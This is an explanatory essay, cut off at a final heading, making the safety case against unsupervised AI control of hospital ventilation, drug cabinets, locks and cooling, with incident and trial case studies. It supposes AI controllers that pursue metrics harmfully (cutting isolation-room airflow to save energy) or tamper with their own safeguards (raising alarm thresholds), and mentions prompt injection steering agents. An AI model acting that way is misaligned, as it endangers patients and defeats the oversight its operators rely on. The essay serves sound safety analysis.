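# The safety case against unsupervised AI control of climate, dispensing, locking and other physical systems

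## How AI comes to control physical equipment

Operational technology consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It runs refineries, waterworks and power stations, as well as ordinary buildings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers ventilation and door access alongside industrial plant. For most of its history, this technology followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency told operators in 2026 that organisations are increasingly adding artificial intelligence to it to improve efficiency and resilience, and that this brings new risks and openings for attack.

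Some of this equipment can injure people. A heating system can overheat a room, a dispensing machine can release the wrong drug, and a lock can hold a door shut during a fire. People therefore disagree about whether an AI system should control such equipment without supervision. The argument that it should not, at least for now, depends on details of how control systems work.

### One room, three control loops

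Most automatic control repeats a short cycle. A sensor measures something, such as room temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value (such as 21 °C), and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump, heater or door lock, turns the command into a physical effect. The effect changes the next measurement, so engineers call the arrangement a control loop.

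A hospital room can contain several control loops. In the ventilation loop, the sensor is a thermometer and the actuator is a motorised flap in the air duct. When the room is too warm, the controller opens the flap to let in more cool air, then closes it as the temperature nears the setpoint.

An automated medicine cabinet keeps drugs in locked drawers. A nurse signs in and selects a patient and a drug, the controller checks the request against the orders on file, and an electric latch releases one drawer. At a door, a reader scans a badge and sends its data to a door controller, which checks the holder's access rights and either releases the lock or keeps it locked.

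If the ventilation flap is slightly out of position, the next temperature reading shows the error and the controller corrects it. The cabinet and the door lack this kind of feedback. The cabinet's sensors register that a drawer opened, but not whether this patient should receive this drug. The door's sensors register whether the door is shut, but not whether someone behind it needs to get out. In both cases the correction has to come from outside the control loop, usually from a person.

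### The layers above the room

According to NIST, control loops can also be layered, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. The thermometer and flap in the hospital room connect to a small local controller, perhaps in a box above the ceiling. That controller takes its setpoint from a building management system, which supervises many rooms and gives the hospital's engineers a screen to work from. The business network, which holds staff records, maintenance orders and energy bills, is the layer above that.

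Engineers commonly sort these layers by the Purdue Model, which has levels numbered 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI typically sits. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table adds the hospital room to the model.

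| Layer | In the hospital | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices (level 0) | Thermometer, air flap, badge reader, lock | Source of data for training models |
| Local controllers (level 1) | Room controller, door controller | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| Supervisory systems (levels 2 and 3) | Building management system and its screens | Predictive models that flag failing equipment, forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators |
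| Business networks (levels 4 and 5) | Maintenance orders, staff records, energy accounts | Language models and AI agents, potentially working on exported data |

The medicine cabinet's software usually exchanges data directly with the pharmacy and patient-record systems, so the path from an office computer to a drawer latch can be shorter than the diagram shows.

Vendors have since brought language-model agents down from the business network into the supervisory layers. In October 2026 Honeywell (2026), a large maker of building and plant controls, introduced Forge Cognition, a platform whose AI agents interpret alarms and equipment data and can coordinate actions across a site's existing systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that a pilot is under way at a campus of the chip maker NVIDIA. For chemical plants, Honeywell offers Experion Cognition,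 an AI layer on top of its established control system that recommends corrective actions and in some cases executes them, according to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms*. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* reports that the company showed it live at a plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. R-Zero connects its AI platform to owners' existing building management systems, and Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) names healthcare among the sectors adopting it. All of this comes from vendors' announcements or trade press that repeats them, so it is decent evidence of what is on sale but weak evidence of how well the products work.

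In these products the AI sits above conventional controllers and leaves them in place. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of research on language models in control systems, find the same division of labour across the field and give it a mathematical form. In simplified notation, the fast controller computes its command *u* from the measured state *x* and a set of parameters *θ*:

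*u*(*t*) = *κ*(*x*(*t*); *θ*)

Here *κ* is the conventional control rule, which runs every few milliseconds. The language model supplies only *θ*, for example a setpoint or a limit, and updates it every few seconds or minutes. The old value stays in force until the next update. If the model's value is off by *δ* and the control rule responds smoothly to its parameters, the command is off by at most *L* × |*δ*|, where *L* is how strongly the rule reacts to a change in *θ*. For example, if a heating controller opens its valve by 10 percentage points for each degree the temperature is below the setpoint, a setpoint 3 degrees too high will open the valve at most 30 points too far.

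This is useful because engineers already have good methods for loops with limited disturbances. But it requires *δ* to have a limit, or at least a known probability of exceeding one, and Du and Chan assume such a limit rather than derive it from the behaviour of any model. They offer the result as a design template, not as a theorem, and consider the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. A stable system can also be unsafe, since a well-made inner loop will hold a room steadily at 35 °C if that is the setpoint it receives. Their architecture therefore also passes the model's output through a safety filter before anything acts on it.

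### Three things called automation

People use the word "automation" for systems that differ a good deal in what anyone can know about them beforehand.

A thermostat runs on fixed logic. It turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, so an engineer can list every output it will produce. Much industrial control works the same way, with longer lists of rules. Such a system can still break or carry out a bad rule, but a patient reviewer can read the rule and find the fault.

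A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, often in a simulated building, and a scoring rule strengthens those that lead to good results. The trained controller may take in dozens of readings and a weather forecast, then output a setpoint for every room. It has no written rule for a reviewer to read, and engineers can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations of readings.

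LLM agents add two further difficulties. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots, and it becomes an agent when it can issue commands through software tools as well as write text. The first difficulty is that its inputs are open-ended. Besides temperatures, it may take in equipment manuals, maintenance orders and staff messages, and an outsider can steer what it does by planting text in any of these, which engineers call prompt injection. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, and noted that few designs check where such text comes from. The second difficulty is that the agent's outputs vary. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model, as CISA points out, so the same situation may not produce the same command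 twice.

The three kinds also differ in reach. A thermostat can send two commands. An agent can send whatever its tools permit, which may include commands to ventilation, cabinets and doors. The useful measure of a controller's danger is therefore its worst available command, the most harmful instruction it can send that the equipment would carry out. This depends far more on wiring, permissions and mechanical limits than on the controller's intelligence, so a mediocre program with access to the drug drawers is more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only dim the lights.

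### Four degrees of authority

Suppose an AI system finds that the hospital could save energy by cutting the airflow to the room overnight. If the system can only advise, it displays the proposal and an engineer decides whether to change the setpoint. If it needs approval to act, it prepares the command and sends it once the engineer confirms, an arrangement called human in the loop. If it can act under supervision, the command takes effect at once while the engineer monitors the readings and can reverse it, an arrangement called human on the loop. Control is unsupervised when no person approves commands or watches closely enough to stop a harmful one in time.

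The words "in time" matter in that definition because they make supervision depend on the whole arrangement, including how fast harm occurs and who is on shift. The same controller may be supervised on Tuesday afternoon and unsupervised at three the next morning, when the only engineer on duty is in another building. Honeywell offers its platform in manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes and stresses that operators can override it at any time. The override is useful, but it protects a patient only if somebody notices the problem while harm can still be prevented.

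Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up an early scale of this sort, with ten levels, for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later researchers refined it, and the levels of driving automation for cars follow the same idea (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. An "approver" steps in when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. An "observer" can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. An observer may or may not count as a supervisor in the sense used here, depending on whether anyone is reading the logs.

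Neubauer and colleagues' four levels are closer to the four degrees above, except that their upper two are separated by stakes. The two lower levels keep a person in the decision. In the upper two, the language model acts alone, either on low-risk tasks such as comfort setpoints or on high-risk ones such as emergency ventilation and boiler shutdown. They found no study that put a language model in an autonomous high-risk role, and none that reported sustained operation in a real building, though the studies they reviewed run only to March 2026 and published research trails what vendors sell. It seems better to keep authority and stakes separate, because a risk label fixed to a command would hide differences between settings. A temperature setpoint that is a matter of comfort in an office may be more than that in a ward for frail patients.

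### The argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. It sets out each claim that safety depends on, with the tests, calculations or operating records that support that claim.

The argument against unsupervised AI control is that nobody can yet make an adequate safety case for it. This claim is weaker than saying that AI controllers are dangerous, but harder to dismiss, because a long run without accidents does not by itself refute it. The argument has five premises.

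1. A physical command can do harm that nobody can undo, and the harm can arrive before anyone corrects the command.
2. Test records do not show the reliability that rare conditions demand.
3. Nobody can take the controller's good faith for granted. Good faith here means that the controller pursues its operator's purposes, reports truthfully and serves no one else. It describes behaviour and implies nothing about motives.
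4. A safeguard that the controller can influence does not count as a safeguard against the controller.
5. Human supervision works only under conditions that designers must build in.

Operators should withhold unsupervised control from an AI wherever the worst command available to it could injure someone, until someone shows that such control is acceptable for that use and setting.

An engineer writing the missing safety case could not rely on staff to find and fix mistakes, as they do with most software, because some harm can't be undone. Correcting a patient's record does not remove a drug already in the bloodstream. A good operating history covers ordinary days, so it provides little evidence of how the controller would behave if a sensor failed during a heatwave. Careful training is not enough either, because a sound design does not guarantee how an agent will behave after it has taken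 in a planted instruction.

Protection can still come from outside the controller, but the premises set conditions on it. An alarm that sounds at 28 °C protects the patient in the hospital room only if the AI system cannot raise the threshold to 40 °C. A mechanical stop on the heating valve meets this condition because no software can move it. A nurse or engineer can also provide protection if she has the information, time and means to intervene. An operator who supplies these protections may have a safety case after all, or may have made the worst available command harmless, in which case the conclusion no longer applies to that equipment.

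The argument also assumes, though its supporters do not always say so, that when evidence is missing, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to remove the supervision. One can object that supervision takes money and attention, that human operators also make mistakes, and that a hospital short of night staff might be safer with an imperfect controller than with nobody at the panel. This objection has some force, but how much depends on the equipment. It is weakest where the harm is grave and a simple physical limit or a check by a second person would prevent it cheaply.

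The case against unsupervised AI control does not apply to thermostats, which have few enough outputs to check one by one and don't process language that an outsider could plant. It also doesn't apply to automatic shutdowns, even though these act with no person involved. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. It is often the best protection available, and NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing that some processes require. Such a system differs from an AI controller because it has a narrow task, a rule that anyone can inspect and, in many plants, independence from the ordinary controls.

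The conclusion also doesn't cover AI that only gives advice, because a person decides whether a proposal reaches the actuator. This exception holds only while the person actually judges the proposals; Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals among the open problems of their approver level. Many hospital uses of AI don't involve actuators at all. WAM's *Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi charts course towards autonomous hospital by 2030* (2026) reports that the hospital plans to automate documentation, scheduling and logistics, with staff approving the AI's entries in medical records and no automation of direct patient care.

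The conclusion is also provisional. Neubauer and colleagues rated none of their 66 studies ready for industry to adopt, but they say the ratings reflect current evidence and set no permanent limit. They think changing them would take rigorous field testing, not just a more capable model.

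## Why a harmful physical command differs from a software error: heating, cooling and ventilation

Climate equipment is a hard case for the argument's first premise, that a physical command can do permanent harm before anyone corrects it. Heating and ventilation mostly work slowly, people tolerate a few degrees either way, and most wrong thermostat settings cause annoyance at worst.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling program books two patients into the same appointment. A clerk notices, restores the earlier version of the schedule and phones one of the patients. Restoring the earlier version, which software engineers call a rollback, leaves the program as if the error had never happened. A heating or ventilation error can differ from an ordinary software error like this one in four ways.

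### What a correction leaves behind

A building cannot be restored to an earlier version, as software often can. If a controller overheats a ward at night, an engineer can reset it in the morning, but a frail patient who has already suffered heatstroke will still need treatment.

Heating may continue after the command stops, because equipment stores energy. For example, a ward room might have a heated concrete floor of 20 m², 10 cm thick. The concrete weighs about 4.6 tonnes and holds about 4 megajoules for each degree of warming. A floor gives off very roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree by which it is warmer than the room. If the floor is 10 °C warmer than the room when the engineer turns the heating off, it goes on supplying about 2 kilowatts, as much as a portable fan heater, and that output takes around four hours to halve. If the engineer corrects the setpoint at 4 a.m.,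 the patient will be in a warm room until breakfast unless she also opens a window or moves the patient.

Climate systems also affect people who never use them. A patient asleep in bed or a visitor in the corridor has no screen to check and may not know that a controller exists. Software errors can affect outsiders too (a wrong credit record can stop someone from getting a mortgage), so this is a difference of degree. It still matters because users often find a program's mistakes, whereas a sleeping patient won't notice that a controller has made one.

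Finally, there is the time available. Process safety time is the time between a dangerous fault or command and the harm, if nothing intervenes. A correction prevents the harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(reach) + *t*(work) < *T*

where *T* is the process safety time and the terms on the left are the times that people or equipment need to notice the problem, choose a response, get to the right place and have the response take effect. The last term is easy to forget. In the ward with the heated floor it could be hours.

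Not every heating error is dangerous. An office that drifts to 26 °C has a process safety time so long that the concept hardly applies. The premise holds if *T* is short or the harm is permanent in some rooms, and designers can often identify those rooms by calculation.

### A server room without cooling

Suppose a sealed room of 500 m³ contains computers that draw 100 kilowatts. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and the cooling system normally removes it as fast as it appears. Then the cooling stops, perhaps because of a fault or perhaps because a controller commanded it. (Some operators already let AI systems run data-centre cooling.)

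The air in the room weighs about 600 kg, and warming one kilogram of air by one degree takes about 1,000 joules. If all the heat went into the air, the temperature would rise by

100,000 W ÷ (600 kg × 1,000 J/kg°C) ≈ 0.17 °C per second

or about 10 °C a minute. A room at 20 °C would reach 40 °C, roughly where such equipment approaches its limits, in two minutes.

Real rooms warm more slowly because their contents and surfaces absorb heat too. Suppose the racks and computers weigh 5 tonnes and behave like steel, which takes about 500 joules per kilogram per degree. They can absorb 2.5 megajoules for each degree, about four times as much as the air. If metal and air warmed together, the temperature would rise by a little under 2 °C a minute and the room would reach 40 °C in about ten minutes. The walls and floor also absorb heat, but heat travels through concrete so slowly that only a thin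 surface layer contributes in the first minutes. The air can also warm faster than the metal. Ten minutes to perhaps half an hour seems a fair range for a room like this to reach 40 °C, but a real safety case would need measurements.

Few technicians can reach a locked plant room within ten minutes at night, let alone repair a chiller in that time. Many computers shut down when they overheat, which protects the hardware but stops whatever was running on it. Some equipment is also dangerous to stop.

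### London, 19 July 2022

On the day London first reached 40 °C, two hospital data centres failed within hours of each other. In its *Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident*, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the National Health Service trust that runs both hospitals, attributed the failures to poor cooling, old equipment, muddled responsibilities and a slow response on the day. No AI controller or attacker was involved, so the case provides no evidence of how often AI controllers make mistakes, but it is good evidence of how long people take to respond when a room overheats.

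| Time | At the Guy's data centre |
|---|---|
| 11:29 | First high-temperature alert, at 26 °C |
| 11:54 | Staff call for an engineer from the cooling contractor |
| 12:18 | First air-conditioning unit shuts down |
| 12:50 | Air conditioning fails after repeated shutdowns |
| 13:34 | Staff begin switching off computers to reduce the heat |
| 13:55 | The engineer arrives |
| 14:10 | The engineer starts cooling the condensers; the room is at 45 °C |
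| 14:16 | The room reaches 50.3 °C |
| 17:20 | Temperatures are back to normal |

The engineer took two hours and one minute to arrive. Staff had called him 24 minutes before the first unit shut down, which is more warning than a sudden bad command would give, but he still arrived more than an hour after the air conditioning failed. The room warmed far more slowly than in the worked example, probably in part because its cooling failed in stages. The warming sped up towards the end. If the last two readings are comparable, the room gained more than 5 °C in six minutes, some time after staff had begun switching off computers.

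A better-prepared team could have done more. Forecasters had predicted the heat days earlier, and spraying the condensers (the outdoor units that release the heat) with cold water was a known remedy. A broken hose connector delayed the spraying at St Thomas'. At Guy's, nobody had prepared for it, and staff had trouble finding a water supply on the roof. Earlier spraying might have prevented the failure, according to the review. The two-hour figure therefore reflects one unprepared response, but a designer who assumes a faster one should have to show that the necessary equipment and water supply are ready.

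The St Thomas' data centre shows the risk of taking process safety time from a specification sheet. Its temperature peaked at 36.2 °C, below the 40 °C operating limit, but its storage disks still began to fail. The trust could not separate the effects of heat, dry air and the age of the equipment, and thinks a combination is likely. Each group of 20 to 22 disks could survive the loss of two. Reports of failed disks continued until 22:00, more than four hours after the room had returned to its normal temperature. The remote link that reported conditions in the room also ran on this storage system, and had dropped out at 13:28, almost an hour before the disks began to fail.

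The two data centres were meant to back each other up, but they were less than two miles apart and exposed to the same heat. The failures disrupted 371 IT systems, including patient records and electronic prescribing, and staff switched to paper. Over the next two weeks, planned surgical admissions fell to 71% of the usual July level and diagnostic tests to 68%. Electronic prescribing was restored ten days after the failure. The trust closed the incident on 21 September, though by then it was also dealing with an unrelated cyberattack on a supplier.

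When the review came out, investigators had linked no deaths or severe injuries to the outage. They had found 20 cases of low harm, mostly short delays and small medication or copying errors, and one case of moderate harm, in which a patient could not receive a transplant when donor organs became available. Surgeons elsewhere transplanted one of the organs into another patient, but the other could not be transplanted. The first patient later had a successful transplant. Repairing the air conditioning could not recover the unused organ, and the patient who missed it presumably did not know about the room that overheated.

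### Data loss can also be permanent

The London case also supports an objection to distinguishing harmful physical commands from software errors. The computer rooms overheated, not the wards, so the harm reached patients through the loss of software. Some data may also have been permanently lost. The last full backup was from the day before, which put up to 24 hours of changes on eleven storage components at risk, and the trust sent disks to a forensic recovery company to try to recover them. A deleted file with no copy is as irrecoverable as a spoiled organ. A leaked medical record can't be made secret again, and a wrong dose in a prescribing system can kill someone even if no actuator is faulty.

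The division between reversible software errors and irreversible physical ones is therefore too simple, but two differences remain. First, people can prepare for data loss by making copies, which is cheap and which the trust had mostly done, but no backup can restore a patient injured by heatstroke. Second, a wrong record usually has to pass through a further decision before it injures anyone. A pharmacist may question the dose, or a nurse may notice that the patient is half the usual weight. A command to a heater or a fan has no such step after it unless a designer adds one.

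Both differences have exceptions. When a prescribing system is wired directly to a pump, no further decision comes between its output and the dose, and a fan command in an empty warehouse endangers nobody. The argument's conclusion still holds in these cases, because it depends on whether the worst available command could injure someone, not on whether the command is "physical". The premise explains why equipment that heats, cools or moves air so often has a command that could.

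### An isolation room

Ventilation can do harm that no thermometer registers. Hospitals put patients with airborne infections such as tuberculosis in isolation rooms, where fans replace the air many times an hour. If the room receives *N* air changes an hour, the air mixes perfectly and nobody adds new particles, the concentration *C* falls from its starting value *C*₀ as

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(−*Nt*)

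Clearing 99% of the particles, so that *C*/*C*₀ is 0.01, takes ln(100)/*N* hours. That is about 23 minutes at 12 air changes an hour, 46 minutes at 6, and 138 minutes at 2. Real rooms have still corners and curtains, so clearing the particles usually takes longer than calculated.

If a patient who keeps coughing releases *G* particles an hour into a room of volume *V* with *N* air changes an hour, the concentration settles at *G*/(*NV*), where the fans remove particles as fast as the patient adds them. Suppose an AI system that manages energy use cuts the airflow overnight from 12 changes an hour to 2 because the room is expensive to ventilate. The concentration climbs towards six times its usual level. The room stays at 21 °C and the energy bill falls, so the change looks like a success by the measures the system optimises.

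If a nurse notices and restores the airflow, the concentration returns to within a tenth of normal in about 20 minutes, on the same assumption of perfect mixing. But she may have spent an hour at the bedside before noticing, and she has already inhaled whatever was in the air.

Pressure matters as much as airflow. The fans in an isolation room extract slightly more air than they supply. This keeps the pressure lower than in the corridor, so air leaks in around the door. If a controller slows the extract fan or closes its flap while the supply fan keeps running, air leaks out instead. If supply exceeds extraction by 100 m³ an hour, a 50 m³ room pushes twice its volume of air into the corridor every hour, along with particles from the patient. Rooms for patients with weak immune systems are kept at a higher pressure than the corridor to keep corridor air out, and a reversal lets it in.

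Restoring the setpoint reverses the leak within minutes at most. But particles already in the corridor remain until the corridor's own ventilation clears them, and restoring the setpoint has no effect on those that a passing visitor has breathed in. Symptoms may take days or weeks to appear, and by then staff may not connect them with a fan.

Isolation rooms lose their pressure briefly whenever someone opens the door, and most such exposures infect nobody. The risk depends on the disease, the dose and the time people spend in the air, so a reversal that lasts all night is a greater concern than a brief one. It also has no dependable process safety time, because harm may never come if the corridor is empty, but an exposure that causes infection could begin almost at once if somebody is standing at the door. Designers therefore can't rely on a quick correction and have to prevent the reversal,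 for example with fixed wiring that stops the supply fan whenever the extract fan fails.

### French refrigerators, autumn 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems across France and warmed cold stores. About 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets suffered damage, and temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that French officials later blamed a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although Reuters could not establish exactly how they reached that conclusion. These accounts describe sabotage by people and contain no evidence that an AI controller was involved.

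The attackers used functions that the equipment already had. Freezers can warm themselves to melt the ice that builds up inside them, and internet-connected controllers let contractors monitor many units remotely. The attackers changed settings on these controllers to set off long defrost cycles, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, citing the newspaper Le Monde, reports that they changed a freezer's setting from −22 °C to 150 °C at a store near Bordeaux, and that a technician saw several settings change each second, which suggests an automated script. The worst command that a refrigeration controller accepts is far more harmful than its job requires if it can be set to 150 °C.

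It is debatable how closely the attack resembles a controller's honest mistake. Amir Preminger of the industrial security company Claroty told Infosecurity Magazine that a mistyped parameter could not cause such a defrost, because somebody has to start it deliberately. The attack is therefore weak evidence about accidents, but better evidence of what happens after a harmful command goes through, whoever or whatever sent it.

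At one store in south-western France, the attack probably began at about 11 pm, and staff learned of it at 4 am, when a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* repeats the manager's account that the cold room had reached 50 °C and set off the sprinklers. A Paris store saved most of its fruit and vegetables because one of its suppliers received an alert at 4 am, but by then its freezers were near 40 °C and the frozen food was lost. The Business Times reports that a manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day but threw out all his fresh food because he could no longer be sure it was safe.

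The temperature settings also led to fires in some refrigerators, and French investigators counted at least 15. Fire is the extreme case of stored energy, since resetting a controller does not put it out. The published accounts describe spoiled food and damaged equipment but no injuries, though someone asleep above a shop would have been at risk.

Three weeks later, a similar attack hit three cold stores where the French blood service keeps plasma. Someone had raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds "to extremely high levels", the service said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Cyberattack Hits French Blood Bank Site But No Blood Products Were Compromised* (2026). This time nothing spoiled. Alarms alerted staff, who are on duty round the clock because hospitals can need blood at any hour, and they moved the stock to refrigerators without a network connection, a spokeswoman explains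 in *French blood banks hit alongside cyberattack on European supermarkets* (2026).

The blood service met the time condition that many of the supermarkets had missed. Its alarms alerted staff quickly, its night staff could reach the plasma quickly, and they could use the spare refrigerators without first regaining control of the equipment. A hospital that wants to let an AI system run its cold stores could copy all of this, though it would have to keep paying for night staff.

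## What a good operating record does and does not prove

The French blood service keeps people on duty all night. A hospital that has run an AI controller for a year without an accident might ask whether it still needs to do the same. The argument's second premise implies that it does, because test records do not show that a controller is reliable enough for rare conditions. The fairest way to test this premise is against the best records available, and some are good. Learned controllers have run large cooling plants and part of a chemical plant, and their operators report large energy savings and safe operation.

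### Google's data centres

Google started with a system that only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending settings that would breach operating limits. In a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

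Staff found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 Google had let it act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that every five minutes the system took a set of readings, chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within its safety limits, and sent them to the site. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was managing the cooling "all by itself", whereas Gamble and Gao say that it remained under expert supervision. Both accounts can be true, but nobody approved each command, so the system had a human on the loop at most.

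Google gave the system less freedom than the headline suggests. The software discarded any action it had low confidence in and checked the rest against limits written by the operators. The local control system then checked each command against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched smoothly to a neutral state, with the older rule-based controls as a backup, and staff could switch the AI off at any time. Google also kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Savings still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, measured against the sites' past performance.

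These precautions make the record harder to interpret. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system rejected a command or the backup took over. Without those numbers, an outsider can't distinguish a controller that never made a dangerous mistake from one that made one every week and was stopped each time. The type of controller is also in some doubt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be a more conventional method that predicts and then optimises.

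### Trials in two commercial buildings

More is public about a later version. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with the building-controls company Trane for three months at each of two sites. One was a university cooling plant, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and the existing written rules ran the equipment on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The learned controller used 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the other site.

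Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings. Each setting had a permitted range, such as 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) for chilled water, and 59 further rules excluded forbidden combinations. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. If a quantity had an upper limit *u*, a combination survived only if

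*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions and *σ* is their spread. For example, with a limit of 45 °F, an average prediction of 44 °F passes if the spread is half a degree but fails if it is two degrees. Disagreement among the networks therefore makes the controller more cautious. It usually chose the surviving combination with the best energy score, but about one time in twenty it tried a promising combination that it was less sure about, in order to learn from the result.

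The written rules took over again if the AI broke a limit by more than a set margin or found no permissible action, and staff at either company could switch the AI off. The researchers also left the number of chillers to run to a separate set of written rules, because that decision's effects last for hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The learned controller kept within the 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the written rules did. Some of the limits were too tight for either to meet. This is a respectable result. Small violations were fairly common, so three months was long enough to measure them.

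The researchers also found that an early model scored well on past data while ignoring the settings it was supposed to choose. Those settings had rarely changed under the written rules, so the model could predict the plant's behaviour well from the other readings alone. The researchers discovered the fault only by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. The good score was little evidence that the model could predict the effects of commands nobody had tried.

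### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column heats a mixture to separate liquids that boil at different temperatures. In early 2022, a learned controller ran such a column at a plant of the Japanese chemical company JSR for 35 consecutive days, according to Yokogawa (2022), the control-systems company that built it. Operators had previously set the valves by hand, because conventional controllers could not maintain quality and make the most of waste heat when the weather changed suddenly. The AI's authority was narrower than the announcement's description of it controlling "a chemical plant" suggests, as Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* mentions two valves.

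The controller learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then compared its commands with past operating records, including records from times when something had gone wrong. Next they checked it against live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the plant only after these checks, and the existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, though the announcement gives no details. During the 35 days, people monitored the column and, according to Yokogawa, basically never had to intervene. The products met the required standards, and JSR shipped them.

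The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems, even though outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and says that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. The same model kept working after the maintenance crew modified the plant. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, then adopted the controller for routine use.

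Larger installations have followed. Yokogawa (2025) put several learned controllers in charge of a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* gives preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity. Operators there intervene much less than before, which implies they still intervene sometimes. In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its main plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard.

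At other companies, AI models advise operators instead of controlling equipment directly. The German chemical company Evonik uses AI models in live production, and steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard based on them. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything, but that Evonik is working on sending results to the control system automatically. Google moved from recommendations to automatic control between 2016 and 2018.

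Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell or have bought the controllers. The savings are plausible, and a plant's steam and electricity meters can confirm them. A claim that "no problems" occurred is harder to check, because it depends on what the company counts as a problem.

### Language models at the controls

Language models have a much thinner record as direct controllers. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested them on two tasks, the first of which was planning a recovery from a fault. The researchers generated random maps of a plant's possible states and the permitted moves between them, then asked a model for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. A checker tested each route and sent invalid ones back for up to five more attempts.

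GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, eventually found a valid route on every map, but its first answer was invalid on 14 of 200 maps, including 4 of the 20 largest. Llama 3.2, a small open model, succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps even with retries, and often repeated routes that its instructions told it to avoid. GPT-4o's perfect final score was therefore the result of both the model and the checker. Checking was also easy because the map contained all the relevant information. In a real plant, a move that the map permits might still be dangerous if a valve has stuck.

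In the second task, which was physical, a model had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. On the real equipment, GPT-3.5 was off by 1.03 degrees on average, compared with 0.76 for a standard industrial controller. Vyas and Mercangöz call this "similar", which is fair for a laboratory heater, though GPT-3.5's error was about a third larger. In a simulation of the same heaters, the gap was wider, at 0.62 degrees against 0.21.

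GPT-3.5 took 34 seconds on average to choose a command for the real heaters, and once took 73. The heaters kept following the old command during that time, so the temperatures had changed by the time the new one arrived. Du and Chan treat this as an ordinary control-loop delay, which engineers know how to analyse. The delay is tolerable for a heated floor but not for equipment that can do harm within a minute.

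The models also made physics mistakes. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power and overheated the one that was already hotter. In others, a model ignored heat losses or calculated half a minute of heating as a single step. One set of predictions was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. The researchers' general design hands control to a cautious backup or a person if the model finds no acceptable command, but in the heater experiment the software applied the best command available when the attempts ran out.

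These models are old and current ones would probably do better, so the error figures are weak evidence of what a language model could do today.

### What 840 hours without a failure can show

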